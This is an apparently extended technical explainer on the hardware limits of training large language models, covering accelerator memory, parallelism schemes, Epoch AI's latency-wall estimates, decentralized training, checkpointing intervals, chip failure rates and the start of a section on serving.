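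The amount of DRAM can also determine which optimizer a developer uses. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes training a model with 129 billion parameters on servers that each have eight B200s and about 2.0 TB of DRAM. The DRAM holds the parameters, gradients and optimizer state, all at 32 bits. These take 2.06 TB with Adam, which is slightly too much for one server, but only about 1.55 TB with Muon.

Solid-state drives are larger still, but slow. When the example model is trained on 256 GPUs, each server's share of the optimizer state is about 260 GB. A drive that moves 4 GB per second would take 65 seconds to read that share and probably at least as long to write it back, so with a single drive the transfers would take up the whole step. Using several drives in parallel would make the transfers fast enough, but the drives would still wear out. Over the 231,000 steps of the run, each server would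 write 60 million GB, roughly the total that eight typical 4 TB server drives are rated to write in their lifetimes.

Activations may suit drives better, because the software can discard them after use and has other work to do between writing them and reading them back. *Code generation and runtime techniques for enabling data-efficient deep learning training* presents SSDTrain, which moves activations to drives. Its peak memory use was lower than recomputation's, and the freed space allowed larger batches and faster training. The test models had only three layers, so the result is only weak evidence for how the system would perform on thousands of chips.

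### When a run runs out of memory

A training run fails immediately if its state is too large for memory. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes training small add-on networks that translate a language model's intermediate results into predictions. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the full-size version needed 388 GB for the optimizer, and every such configuration failed before the first step. Smaller batches didn't help, because the size of the optimizer state doesn't depend on batch size. Building the add-on from smaller matrices solved the problem, and memory use peaked at 37 GB per GPU.

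Too many activations can crash a run hours or weeks after it starts. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router occasionally sends an unusually large share of tokens to experts on the same chip. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BaGuaLu-2*, measured this on a model with 423 billion parameters running on 512 GPUs. The busiest expert's load was less than 1.2 times the average in 97.1% of steps, but it reached 2.6 times the average in the rest. With memory set for the average step, utilization was 30.0% until a spike caused a crash, and each restart took 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal steps. With full recomputation, the run was stable, but utilization fell to 24.6%.

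The slower setting is still better, because if every unbalanced step caused a crash, the run would stop about every ten minutes and restarts would reduce effective utilization to about 20%. That estimate excludes the steps lost since the last saved copy and the time an engineer takes to respond. BaGuaLu-2, software by Zhai and colleagues, predicts each batch's memory needs and recomputes, compresses or moves more activations only when it expects a spike. In their own tests, it was 13–14% faster on average than two existing systems.

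A training run can also run out of memory while some is still free, if the free space is split into pieces too small for the next request. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail this way with more than 30% of memory available.

The fix depends on when training runs out of memory. If this happens before the first step, engineers split the state over more chips, change the optimizer or move state to DRAM. If it happens during a step, they can process fewer texts at once, which makes the multiplications smaller and less efficient, or recompute more intermediate results instead of storing them. Moonshot AI recomputes one of the experts' multiplications mainly to avoid running out of memory if routing is uneven early in training.

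### 200 chips or 1,450

The example model's state fills the memory of 200 H100s, but finishing its arithmetic in 60 days takes about 1,450. The state fills only 14% of the 116 TB of HBM on those 1,450 chips. With 200 chips, training would take 435 days, even if the activations fitted. SK Telecom's newer model shows a similar gap. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and about 8.2 trillion tokens of pre-training. Holding that model's state would take 138 H100s, and training it in 60 days would take about 790. Newer chips barely change the gap, because the B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory and 2.3 times its 16-bit speed.

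The gap is far wider for the largest runs. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would have taken roughly 146,000 H100s, which together have 11,700 TB of HBM. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 160 TB for its training state, less than 2% of that total. Memory capacity is therefore very unlikely to limit the size of a model trained on that many chips.

Pre-training a large model would take a small group too long even if it had enough memory. Seven of Moonshot AI's servers, with 56 GPUs, have enough HBM and DRAM to hold the 16 TB of training state, but they would need more than four years to do the arithmetic. Memory capacity matters more when someone adapts a finished model. Training all of the example model's parameters on another 100 billion tokens takes about 560 chip-days. One server with eight H100s could do the arithmetic in 70 days, but it can hold only about a sixth of the training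 state. A small group can reduce the memory it needs by training only a small set of added parameters, though it must still be able to hold the original ones.

A very sparse model could need more chips for memory than for arithmetic, because the state grows with total parameters and the arithmetic only with active ones. For 15.5 trillion tokens in 60 days, the two chip counts would be equal at about 227 total parameters for each active one, compared with 31 in the example model. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on the model's download page. With Adam, its state would fill 560 H100s. It has 56 experts for every one in use, compared with 48 in the example model, so sparsity is rising slowly. Training on less data has the same effect and is more common.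 With about 2 trillion tokens instead of 15.5 trillion, the example model would need as many chips for memory as for arithmetic.

Very long inputs raise the minimum number of chips per text, so developers mostly avoid training on them. Moonshot AI trained the example model on texts of 4,096 tokens, used only 60 billion tokens at a length of 32,000, and then extended the limit to 128,000 with a mathematical adjustment called YaRN. Long inputs are harder to avoid in reinforcement learning on long tasks, because a single attempt can be very long. *FlashNext-RL* allows attempts of up to 131,072 tokens, splits each one across four GPUs, and recomputes all the layers.

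Tight memory mostly slows large training runs. The drop from 30.0% to 24.6% utilization in Zhai and colleagues' work means a run needs 22% more chips to meet the same deadline. The same proportional loss would raise the example model's requirement from 1,450 H100s to about 1,770, even though 200 could hold its state.

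## Connecting accelerators so that they work as one

Training the example model in 60 days takes about 1,450 H100s, all working on the same set of parameters. At every step, each chip needs results from other chips before it can continue, so the network between them limits how many chips can usefully share one run.

### Four ways to divide a run

Developers can divide a run by data, within a layer, by groups of layers or by expert, and large runs combine several of these methods.

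In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different texts. Once per step, the groups add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same adjustment. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices within a layer. Each chip multiplies by its slice, and the chips combine their partial sums after every one or two multiplications. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a group of successive layers and passes every token's intermediate results to the chip with the next group. Expert parallelism puts a layer's experts on different chips. The router sends each token's numbers to the chips with the chosen experts, and those chips send their results back.

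The example model could plausibly be trained on 1,536 H100s. Moonshot AI's layout splits the layers into 16 groups and puts each group on two servers of eight GPUs, so one copy of the model takes 256 GPUs and the cluster holds six copies. A training step of 67 million tokens, the size Moonshot AI used in its own run, would take about 21 seconds at 40% utilization. The network traffic estimates below are based on the model's 61 layers and the 7,168 numbers that represent each token. The times assume that all data travels between servers at 50 GB/s per GPU, a common speed for H100 clusters.

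| Division | What each GPU receives | Amount per step | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six copies of the model | Gradients and updated parameters, once per step | 20 GB | 0.4 seconds |
| 16 groups of layers | Each token's intermediate results, from neighbouring groups | 20 GB | 0.4 seconds |
| Experts over 16 GPUs | Each token's numbers for eight experts, and their results, in every layer | 1,130 GB | 23 seconds |
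| Alternative to dividing by expert: every layer over 16 GPUs | Partial sums, four times per layer | 4,600 GB | 92 seconds |

If every layer were split over 16 GPUs in different servers, communication would take four times as long as the arithmetic. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connections deliver about 450 GB/s to each H100, which would cut the communication time from 92 seconds to 10. The delay on each message matters too, because a chip often cannot start its next multiplication until the partial sums arrive. Developers therefore split layers this way, called tensor parallelism, only where such links exist. For H100s that usually means within one server of eight GPUs, though Nvidia's newer racks extend NVLink to 72. The language model Falcon-180B, for example, trained on 4,096 GPUs as 64 copies. Each copy was divided into 8 groups of layers, with 8 GPUs sharing every layer in a group.

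Expert traffic is easier to manage. About half of it stays inside a server, so the slower network needs 12 seconds instead of 23, and software can overlap most of that time with computation. If the software sends each token to the other server only once and copies it there, the time falls to about 3 seconds.

Dividing a model among chips by groups of layers sends little data between chips but leaves them waiting for one another. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes a schedule that avoids this waiting. In the backward pass, each layer requires two multiplications, one for the gradients of its inputs and one for the gradients of its parameters. The previous group of layers has to wait only for the first, so chips can save the second until they would otherwise be idle. With 16 groups of layers, the schedule needs at least 31 small batches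 per step and about twice the memory of a common alternative.

### Why adding chips stops helping

If a developer adds more copies of the example model but keeps the batch at 67 million tokens, each GPU has less arithmetic to do per step, while the gradient exchange stays at 20 to 23 GB. At about 70,000 GPUs, the arithmetic and the exchange each take about half a second. Beyond that, the exchange determines how long each step takes, so adding more copies saves almost no time.

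The pipeline runs short of work much earlier. If each GPU handles one text of 4,096 tokens at a time, 31 small batches use 2 million tokens per copy. The full batch is then enough for 33 copies, or about 8,400 GPUs. Other arrangements could use more GPUs, but all of them divide the same amount of work.

Delay also adds up. In the formula that Reddi uses for adding up gradients over a ring of N chips,

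time = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × data ÷ bandwidth + 2 × (N − 1) × delay per message

The first term levels off as N grows, but the second keeps rising. With a delay of 5 microseconds, the second term is 10 milliseconds for 1,000 chips and 1 second for 100,000. Other ways of routing the messages make it grow much more slowly.

The obvious remedy is a larger batch, which gives every chip more to do. A batch serves to estimate which adjustment would reduce the model's error, and more text makes the estimate less noisy. Once the noise is small, extra text adds little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adopt:

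progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so twice the arithmetic produces only a third more progress. The critical size is larger for better models because their errors are smaller, which makes them harder to detect, and correcting them takes more text.

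### Epoch AI's limit on efficient training

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, published in November 2024, summarises Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's argument that these effects will limit the size of training runs. It has five main premises:

1. A run lasts three months, so more compute requires more chips.
2. Developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size.
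3. The critical batch size grows only with the cube root of the number of parameters. A larger model needs more steps and has less time for each.
4. Larger models have more layers, and chips must calculate the layers one after another.
5. The chips are H100s in servers of eight, with a slower network between servers.

The number of chips therefore grows faster than the work they can share in one step, so each chip multiplies smaller and smaller matrices. Eventually, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. For models that use all their parameters for every token, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put that point at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

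That is 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and it would take 6.5 million H100s at 40% utilization. The limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic more than on its connections.

### The latency wall

A developer who accepts poor utilization can go beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by buying more chips and more bandwidth. But more chips don't shorten the delay before a single small result arrives, and training consists of a long sequence of such results:

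minimum training time = steps × layers × 4 × delay

The 4 is the number of multiplications per layer that have to wait for earlier results, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that any matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, and they assume 9 microseconds to allow for the network.

With 120 layers, a step takes at least 120 × 4 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds, so 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 7.3 quadrillion tokens, enough for about 365 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that run takes 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 2 × 10³¹. Under these assumptions, a larger run could not finish in three months with any number of chips. Epoch AI's wider analysis of limits to 2030 gives a range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

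Current models are far from the limit. The same formula gives a minimum of eight and a half minutes for the example model's 231,000 steps.

### How the limits depend on the premises

Both limits depend heavily on the assumptions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph recalculated the point where utilization falls under several alternative assumptions, and Epoch AI added the one based on Zhang and colleagues.

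| Change to the assumptions | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink between all GPUs and delays ten times shorter | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch size grows as DeepSeek found in 2024 | 3 × 10³³ |

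The most important assumption in the latency calculation is its batch size of 4 million tokens. The example model used 67 million tokens per step, 17 times as many. Even Zhang and colleagues' rule gives only 28 million for that amount of training data. The latency wall rises with the square of the batch size, so a 17-fold increase alone would raise it by a factor of about 280. However, the example model's batch size doesn't establish the critical batch size, because Moonshot AI may have accepted some wasted arithmetic in return for a faster run.

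Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that making a model sparser raises the latency wall only if the batch size grows faster than the square root of the sparsity. With 20 training tokens for every parameter, active or not, a sparse model needs more steps than a dense one trained with the same compute and batch size. The example model has 31 total parameters for each active one, and the square root of 31 is 5.6, well below the 17-fold increase in batch size. On these figures, its latency wall would be about nine times higher than Epoch AI's, near 2 × 10³² FLOP. The higher efficiency limit for mixture-of-experts models in the table is less certain, because it assumes that each token goes to a single expert, and sending each token to eight creates much more traffic.

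Sparse models may also need fewer layers than the premise about depth implies. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived a rule for the number of layers from earlier dense models. It gives 153 layers for the example model's 1 trillion total parameters but 60 for its 32 billion active parameters. The model has 61 layers, close to the number for its active parameters.

Larger racks weaken the premise about hardware, but less than the table might suggest. NVLink between all GPUs is hypothetical, and a larger rack connects only 72 of them. The largest gains also require lower latency, which Epoch AI says has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware property.

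The 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP figure is therefore better read as the point where 2024 methods would start to lose efficiency than as a barrier. Cost may limit the size of training runs before the network does. At 2024 rental prices for H100s, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

### Training across data centers

Everything so far assumes that all chips combine their gradients at every step, which is impractical over slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* considers a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. A model trained over that connection could have only about 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish in under ten minutes. Data centers have faster links, but the example model's parameters would still take 53 minutes to cross a 5-gigabit connection, compared with 21 seconds for a training step.

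A method called DiLoCo makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site starts from the same parameters and takes dozens or hundreds of training steps on its own data. The sites then average the changes in their parameters, and a second optimizer applies that average to the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo reached a lower error than ordinary data parallelism in many settings, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

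A lower error in predicting text does not guarantee a more useful model. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most tests had compared only prediction error, and few had measured performance on tasks after fine-tuning. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also compared benchmark scores. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens by eight separate groups of chips, averaged 69.8 on text tasks, against 70.1 with ordinary training. On image tasks it scored 58.8, against 58.7. The scores were equally close for a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters.

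In this version, no group waits for all the others. A central program merges the updates that have arrived, but merging too soon can harm the model. In a test with chips of different speeds, the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the program waited for only one group. A short extra wait raised it to 37.0. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

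*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which participants joined over the internet and earned rewards for the computing power they supplied. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s contributing at a time. After every 30 steps, each group sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model's weights, at 2 bits each, and carried the remainder over to the next round. Communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same method needed 12 seconds for every 4.5 minutes.

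The stated connection speed of 500 megabits per second seems too low for the larger model. Each group had to download about 2 GB from each of up to 19 others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The 70 seconds imply a connection of roughly 4 gigabits per second, which is modest for a data center but much faster than most home connections.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1, against 65.5 for LLM360 K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size. After fine-tuning, it did better than K2 at following instructions but worse on school mathematics, where it scored 63.9 against 79.0. The two models learned from different data, so the effect of infrequent synchronization can't be isolated from these scores. The run took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of the example model's compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's.

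DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, which means 256 H100s each for the example model in Moonshot AI's layout. A run described in *Agora* (2026) avoided this by dividing the model's layers among participants connected over the internet. Over 40 days, 330 computers, most with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. About 19 H100s at 40% utilization could have done the same work in that time.

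Infrequent synchronization reduces network traffic but does little about the latency wall, because each site still takes its training steps one after another. Adding sites reduces the number of sequential steps only if the combined batch can grow without wasting data. Large companies may have enough bandwidth without this method. Epoch AI considers links of 4 to 20 million gigabits per second between data centers to be on trend for 2030, which would be enough for conventional training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

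Developers may want to split training across independent groups of chips because chips fail. If 1.2 million chips each fail once a year on average, one fails about every 26 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model leaves out these failures. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues at that scale, ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips spent 58% of its time on useful work. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised the share to 88%.

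## Storing training data and recovering from failures

A training run reads its training data from bulk storage and saves checkpoints there. Checkpoints are copies of the training state from which the run can restart after a failure. In a large cluster, some chip or server fails every few hours or even every few minutes. Without checkpoints, each failure would undo all the training so far.

### How much space the data takes

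A token of English text is about four characters long, and each character takes one byte. The example model's 15.5 trillion tokens therefore take up about 62 TB, which fits on three 30 TB hard disks. Converting the text to token numbers hardly changes the size, because software usually stores each number in four bytes.

Video takes up far more space than text. At 5 megabits per second, a typical rate for high-definition streaming, an hour of video fills 2.25 GB, and 20 million hours fill 45 PB (45,000 TB). That is more than 700 times as much as the text and takes 1,500 hard disks. Storage is therefore a significant cost when training on video, but a minor one when training on text.

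How fast storage must deliver data depends on how fast the model uses it. In the 60-day example run, 1,450 H100s together read text at an average of 12 MB/s, a small fraction of one hard disk's speed. Reading the 45 PB of video once in the same time requires 8.7 GB/s. About 30 hard disks could deliver that if they read the files in order, and storing the video already takes 1,500 disks.

Reading speed matters for models that do little arithmetic on each byte, such as 3D U-Net, which analyses three-dimensional medical scans. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*, a report on benchmark results from September 2026, describes a system that read scans at 584 GB/s to supply 99 simulated B200s. Each simulated chip received almost 6 GB/s, about 700,000 times the rate each H100 in the example run needs.

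### Feeding the chips

Before training on text, developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, convert the rest to token numbers, shuffle it and pack it into sequences of equal length. During training, the general-purpose processors in each server load the next few batches into DRAM while the accelerators work on the current one. Images and video need more work at this stage because the processors have to decompress them and often crop or resize them.

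The processors can be too slow at preparing data even if the drives are fast enough. Reddi gives the example of an image-recognition model that reads about 2 GB of compressed photos per second on eight A100s, or about 18,000 photos per second if each is 110 KB. One software worker prepares about 850 photos per second, so the server needs at least 22 workers. Reddi also calculates that 64 workers would be too few, but that assumes the chips use photos at least three times as fast.

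When data arrives too slowly, accelerators finish a step and wait for the next batch. Steps take longer and utilization falls, but no error message appears. Wan, Liu and colleagues note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) that measures of reading, computing and communication fall together when a run slows down, so a drop in utilization does not reveal its cause. A simple test is to replace the real data with random numbers already in memory. If training speeds up, the data supply was the bottleneck.

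Storage benchmarks measure the share of time that accelerators spend working rather than waiting for data. Nebius' *MLPerf® Storage v3.0 results*, which covers the cloud company's own submission, reports 92.5% for 3D U-Net on 21 simulated B200s. The benchmark calls this accelerator utilization, but a chip can be busy 92.5% of the time and still run at 40% of its peak FLOP/s.

### The size of a checkpoint

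A checkpoint has to contain everything a run needs to continue where it stopped. Reddi counts 14 bytes per parameter. Training keeps 16 in memory, but two of those hold gradients, which the software recalculates at every step and does not save. The example model's checkpoint is therefore about 14 TB, or 10 TB with Muon's smaller optimizer state. The run must also record its position in the training data, which takes very little space.

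MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, gives a checkpoint size of 15 TB for a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. Its figure for a model with 8 billion parameters is 105 GB, which also comes to 14 bytes per parameter if a gigabyte here means 2³⁰ bytes.

Writing a 14 TB checkpoint in 30 seconds takes about 470 GB/s, the combined speed of nearly 120 flash cards at 4 GB/s each. Keeping old checkpoints also takes a lot of space. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes saving 360 checkpoints while training a 65-billion-parameter model. For the example model, 360 checkpoints would fill 5 PB, about 80 times the space of its training text. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), the ByteCheckpoint system keeps checkpoints on SSDs while people still need them for evaluation, then moves them to hard disks.

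Checkpoints were much more demanding than text for Meta's Llama 3 storage system. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the system had 240 PB on 7,500 servers with SSDs and could sustain 2 TB/s, with peaks of 7 TB/s. Text the size of the example model's training data would have filled less than 0.1% of it, but Meta found that checkpoint writes saturated the system for short periods. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter model takes up 5.7 TB and would take about three seconds to write at the sustained speed.

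Newer systems reach similar speeds with far less equipment. In the September 2026 results, the vendor Everpure wrote a checkpoint for a model with 1.25 trillion parameters in 17.7 seconds, at 942 GB/s, using 30 data servers and a separate system to track the files. Reading it back took 29 seconds. *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, reports nearly 1 TB/s from 128 of the Aurora supercomputer's 1,024 storage servers. These are benchmark results, and MLCommons audited the vendors' submissions, but several of the largest storage suppliers did not take part. No public figures for the storage behind a newer frontier model seem to be as detailed as Meta's.

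### How often to save

If a run stops to save its state too often, it wastes time on saving. If it saves too rarely, each failure destroys more work. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, express the trade-off as

time lost per failure = save time × (time between failures ÷ interval) + interval ÷ 2 + restart time

The first term is the total time spent saving checkpoints between two failures. The second is the time spent repeating lost work, which averages half an interval because a failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints. The restart time does not depend on the interval.

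A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where a small change in the interval affects both equally, which is where save time × time between failures ÷ interval² equals ½. Solving for the interval gives

best interval = √(2 × save time × time between failures)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly formula, after J. W. Young and J. T. Daly, who published versions of it in 1974 and 2006. At this interval, saving takes as much time as repeating lost work, and together they take up a share of the running time equal to √(2 × save time ÷ time between failures).

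Llama 3's largest model trained on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. The often-quoted figure of 2.8 hours also counts 47 planned interruptions. The table assumes that each save stops training for 30 seconds. Its last column applies the same failure rate per chip to 150,000 chips, about the number that could have trained Grok 4 in 100 days.

| | 16,384 chips | 150,000 chips |
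|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 20 minutes |
| Best interval between checkpoints | 14 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Time spent saving | 3.7% | 11% |
| Time spent repeating lost work | 3.7% | 11% |
| Total loss, without restarts | 7% | 22% |

The share lost grows with the square root of the number of chips, so it triples with nine times as many chips. Keeping it at 7% with 150,000 chips would require cutting the save time ninefold, to 3.3 seconds, which means writing the example model's checkpoint at more than 4 TB/s.

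MLCommons uses a simpler rule, which is to save about 20 times between failures and spend no more than 5% of the time saving. For 16,000 chips, this means a 28-second save every 9.3 minutes. Saving and repeated work together then take 7.5% of the time, compared with 7.1% at the best interval, so the exact interval matters little. For 100,000 chips, each save can take at most 4.4 seconds and must happen every 1.5 minutes. In MLCommons's figures, failures increase in proportion to cluster size, although it describes the increase as exponential.

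According to *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013), the Young–Daly formula works only if saving and restarting take little time compared with the time between failures. A cluster that fails every 20 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart does not meet that condition. Saxena and colleagues give a version of the formula that also includes restart time. For this cluster, it puts the best interval between checkpoints at 6 minutes instead of 4.5. Either interval leaves only about 55% of the time for useful training, because restarts take more time than saving and repeated work combined.

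### How often chips fail

These results depend on a constant failure rate per chip, but that rate varies widely. Llama 3's run had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 chip-hours, or one per chip every 5.8 years. Problems with the GPUs, including their memory, caused 58.7% of the interruptions, so a GPU fault occurred about once in 86,000 chip-hours. That agrees with *FFTrainer* (2025), which gives a range of 80,000 to 100,000 hours for most GPUs.

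*TrainMover* (2024) cites a much worse figure from Meta, one failure every 7.9 hours in a job on 1,024 GPUs. That is about one per 8,100 chip-hours, close to the one failure per chip per year that Douillard and colleagues assumed in their simulations. At this rate, a run on 150,000 chips would have a failure about every three minutes, and it could not make progress if it needed ten minutes to restart.

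Failures can also become rarer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 83,000 chip-hours, a rate about 40% lower than in Llama 3's run. At that rate, a job on 150,000 such chips would be interrupted every 33 minutes. Faults in HBM had become the largest cause, at 23% of interruptions, while faulty GPU processors, the largest cause for Llama 3, accounted for only 7%.

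Some faults corrupt the calculation without stopping it. In one case, Meta's engineers found that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, had jumped to values above 10 million. Numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which the engineers traced to seven servers. Finding a cause took from hours to days. By the time anyone notices such a fault, the latest checkpoint may contain the bad numbers, so Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint.

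### Saving without stopping

The save time in the formula includes only the time that training is stopped. The chips can copy their state to server DRAM in a second or less, then resume training while other software writes the copy to storage. If each save stops training for one second instead of 30, the loss with 150,000 chips falls from 22% to about 4%, with a checkpoint every 49 seconds. The storage system must still write each 14 TB copy within those 49 seconds, which requires 285 GB/s.

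DeepSeek used this method by 2024. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes saving checkpoints in the background every five minutes, with each server writing more than 10 GB per second. At that speed, the 192 servers of a 1,536-GPU cluster would write the example model's checkpoint in about seven seconds, if the central storage could keep up.

DRAM copies can also allow recovery from a failure without reading from central storage. A copy in the same server's DRAM survives a software crash but is lost if the server breaks, so another server has to hold one too. ByteDance's system, described by Wan and colleagues, avoids keeping the only copies on machines that are likely to fail together. It saves after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%. *TierCheck* (2026) adds another copy in case a whole rack fails. It reports faster recovery than earlier systems, but only in tests on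 16 GPUs with deliberately triggered failures.

### Replacing machines and restarting

A cluster can recover sooner if working machines are ready to replace the broken ones. The team behind LLM360 K2 kept four spare servers for 60 in use and had hardware problems almost every week. Large clusters need fewer spares in proportion to their size. A cluster of 150,000 chips with a failure every 20 minutes has about 71 failures a day. If each failure took a server out of service for a week, about 500 servers would be out at any time, less than 3% of the total. Many faults need only a reboot, so fewer would probably be out in practice.

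Spare machines also make it less important to find the exact fault. Wan and colleagues report that errors with a clear message take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. A job that hangs can take much longer, and one took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. When quick checks don't find the fault, ByteDance's software removes the whole group of suspect machines, including some healthy ones, and continues with spares that have already passed their tests. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, prepared spares made recovery up to 10.9 times faster.

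Engineers also restart runs on purpose to change code or data. These restarts made up 17% of the incidents in three months of ByteDance's records. The software can delay such changes until a failure forces a restart, which avoids a separate interruption.

Restarting takes longer in larger clusters, partly because all chips have to reconnect to one another. With Meta's software, this took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Less specialised software can be far slower, and *FFTrainer* cites 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load the next batches of data. Even with spares ready, a full restart took Meta up to ten minutes at the largest scale.

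### Restarting only part of the cluster

If a run uses data parallelism and one copy of the model fails, the others can continue with slightly less data per step while engineers or software repair it. The repaired copy then has to catch up. In Meta's method, it downloads the state from the end of the previous step while the other copies train on new data. When the copies add up their gradients, it contributes zeros, which do not change the sum. Every copy then makes the same adjustment, so they all match again.

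Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, with 12 copies of a model on 8,192 GPUs each. When they shut down one copy, the whole cluster stopped for about three minutes. The other 11 then continued at normal speed, and lost another 100 seconds when the repaired copy returned.

The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. If each restart takes ten minutes, that leaves 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. Restarting one copy of the model at a time raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

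| Run | GPUs | Time spent on useful training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | Over 90% | Measured |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Measured over three months |
| Meta (2026) | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Measured on a recurring job |
| Meta (2026), full restarts | About 100,000 | 44% | Calculated |
| Meta (2026), partial restarts | About 100,000 | 80% | Calculated after one test |

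The last two rows are less certain than the measured ones. The 80% figure assumes that each failure halts training for three minutes, but in Meta's test the halt lasted nearly five. With the measured delays, the share is about 72%. Meta expects software fixes to remove the difference but had not yet repeated the test.

The 18 minutes between failures is also hard to reconcile with the paper's record of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, full restarts would leave 80% of the time for training, and partial restarts 93%. However, the 44% for full restarts leaves out the work they have to repeat, so it understates the advantage of partial restarts. That advantage seems real, but its size depends on the failure rate, which is unclear from the paper.

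Training with missing copies could harm the model, because some steps use less data. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs by training models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens each. Even when three copies were missing for 4,000 steps at a time, the final error and test scores were indistinguishable from those of an uninterrupted run. Meta could not afford a full-length comparison at the scale where it would use the method.

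Partial restarts also need memory, because each copy has to hold the complete training state. With more copies, a failure removes a smaller part of the cluster, but each copy has fewer chips to store the same state. Meta settled on 10 to 20 copies and moves part of the optimizer state to server DRAM to free memory on the chips.

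## Serving the trained model to users

A company trains a model once but serves it for as long as people use it. Serving needs no gradients or optimizer state, so the example model fits in 0.5 TB at 4 bits per parameter. The chips must also hold a record of every conversation in progress. With many users and long texts, these records can take more memory than the model.

### Prefill and decode

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. Each layer turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. A token's keys and values never change, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer.

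In the second stage, decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Only the newest token passes through the layers. The chips compare its query with the stored keys and add its key and value to the cache. Without the cache, they would have to recalculate the keys and values of the whole text for every new token.

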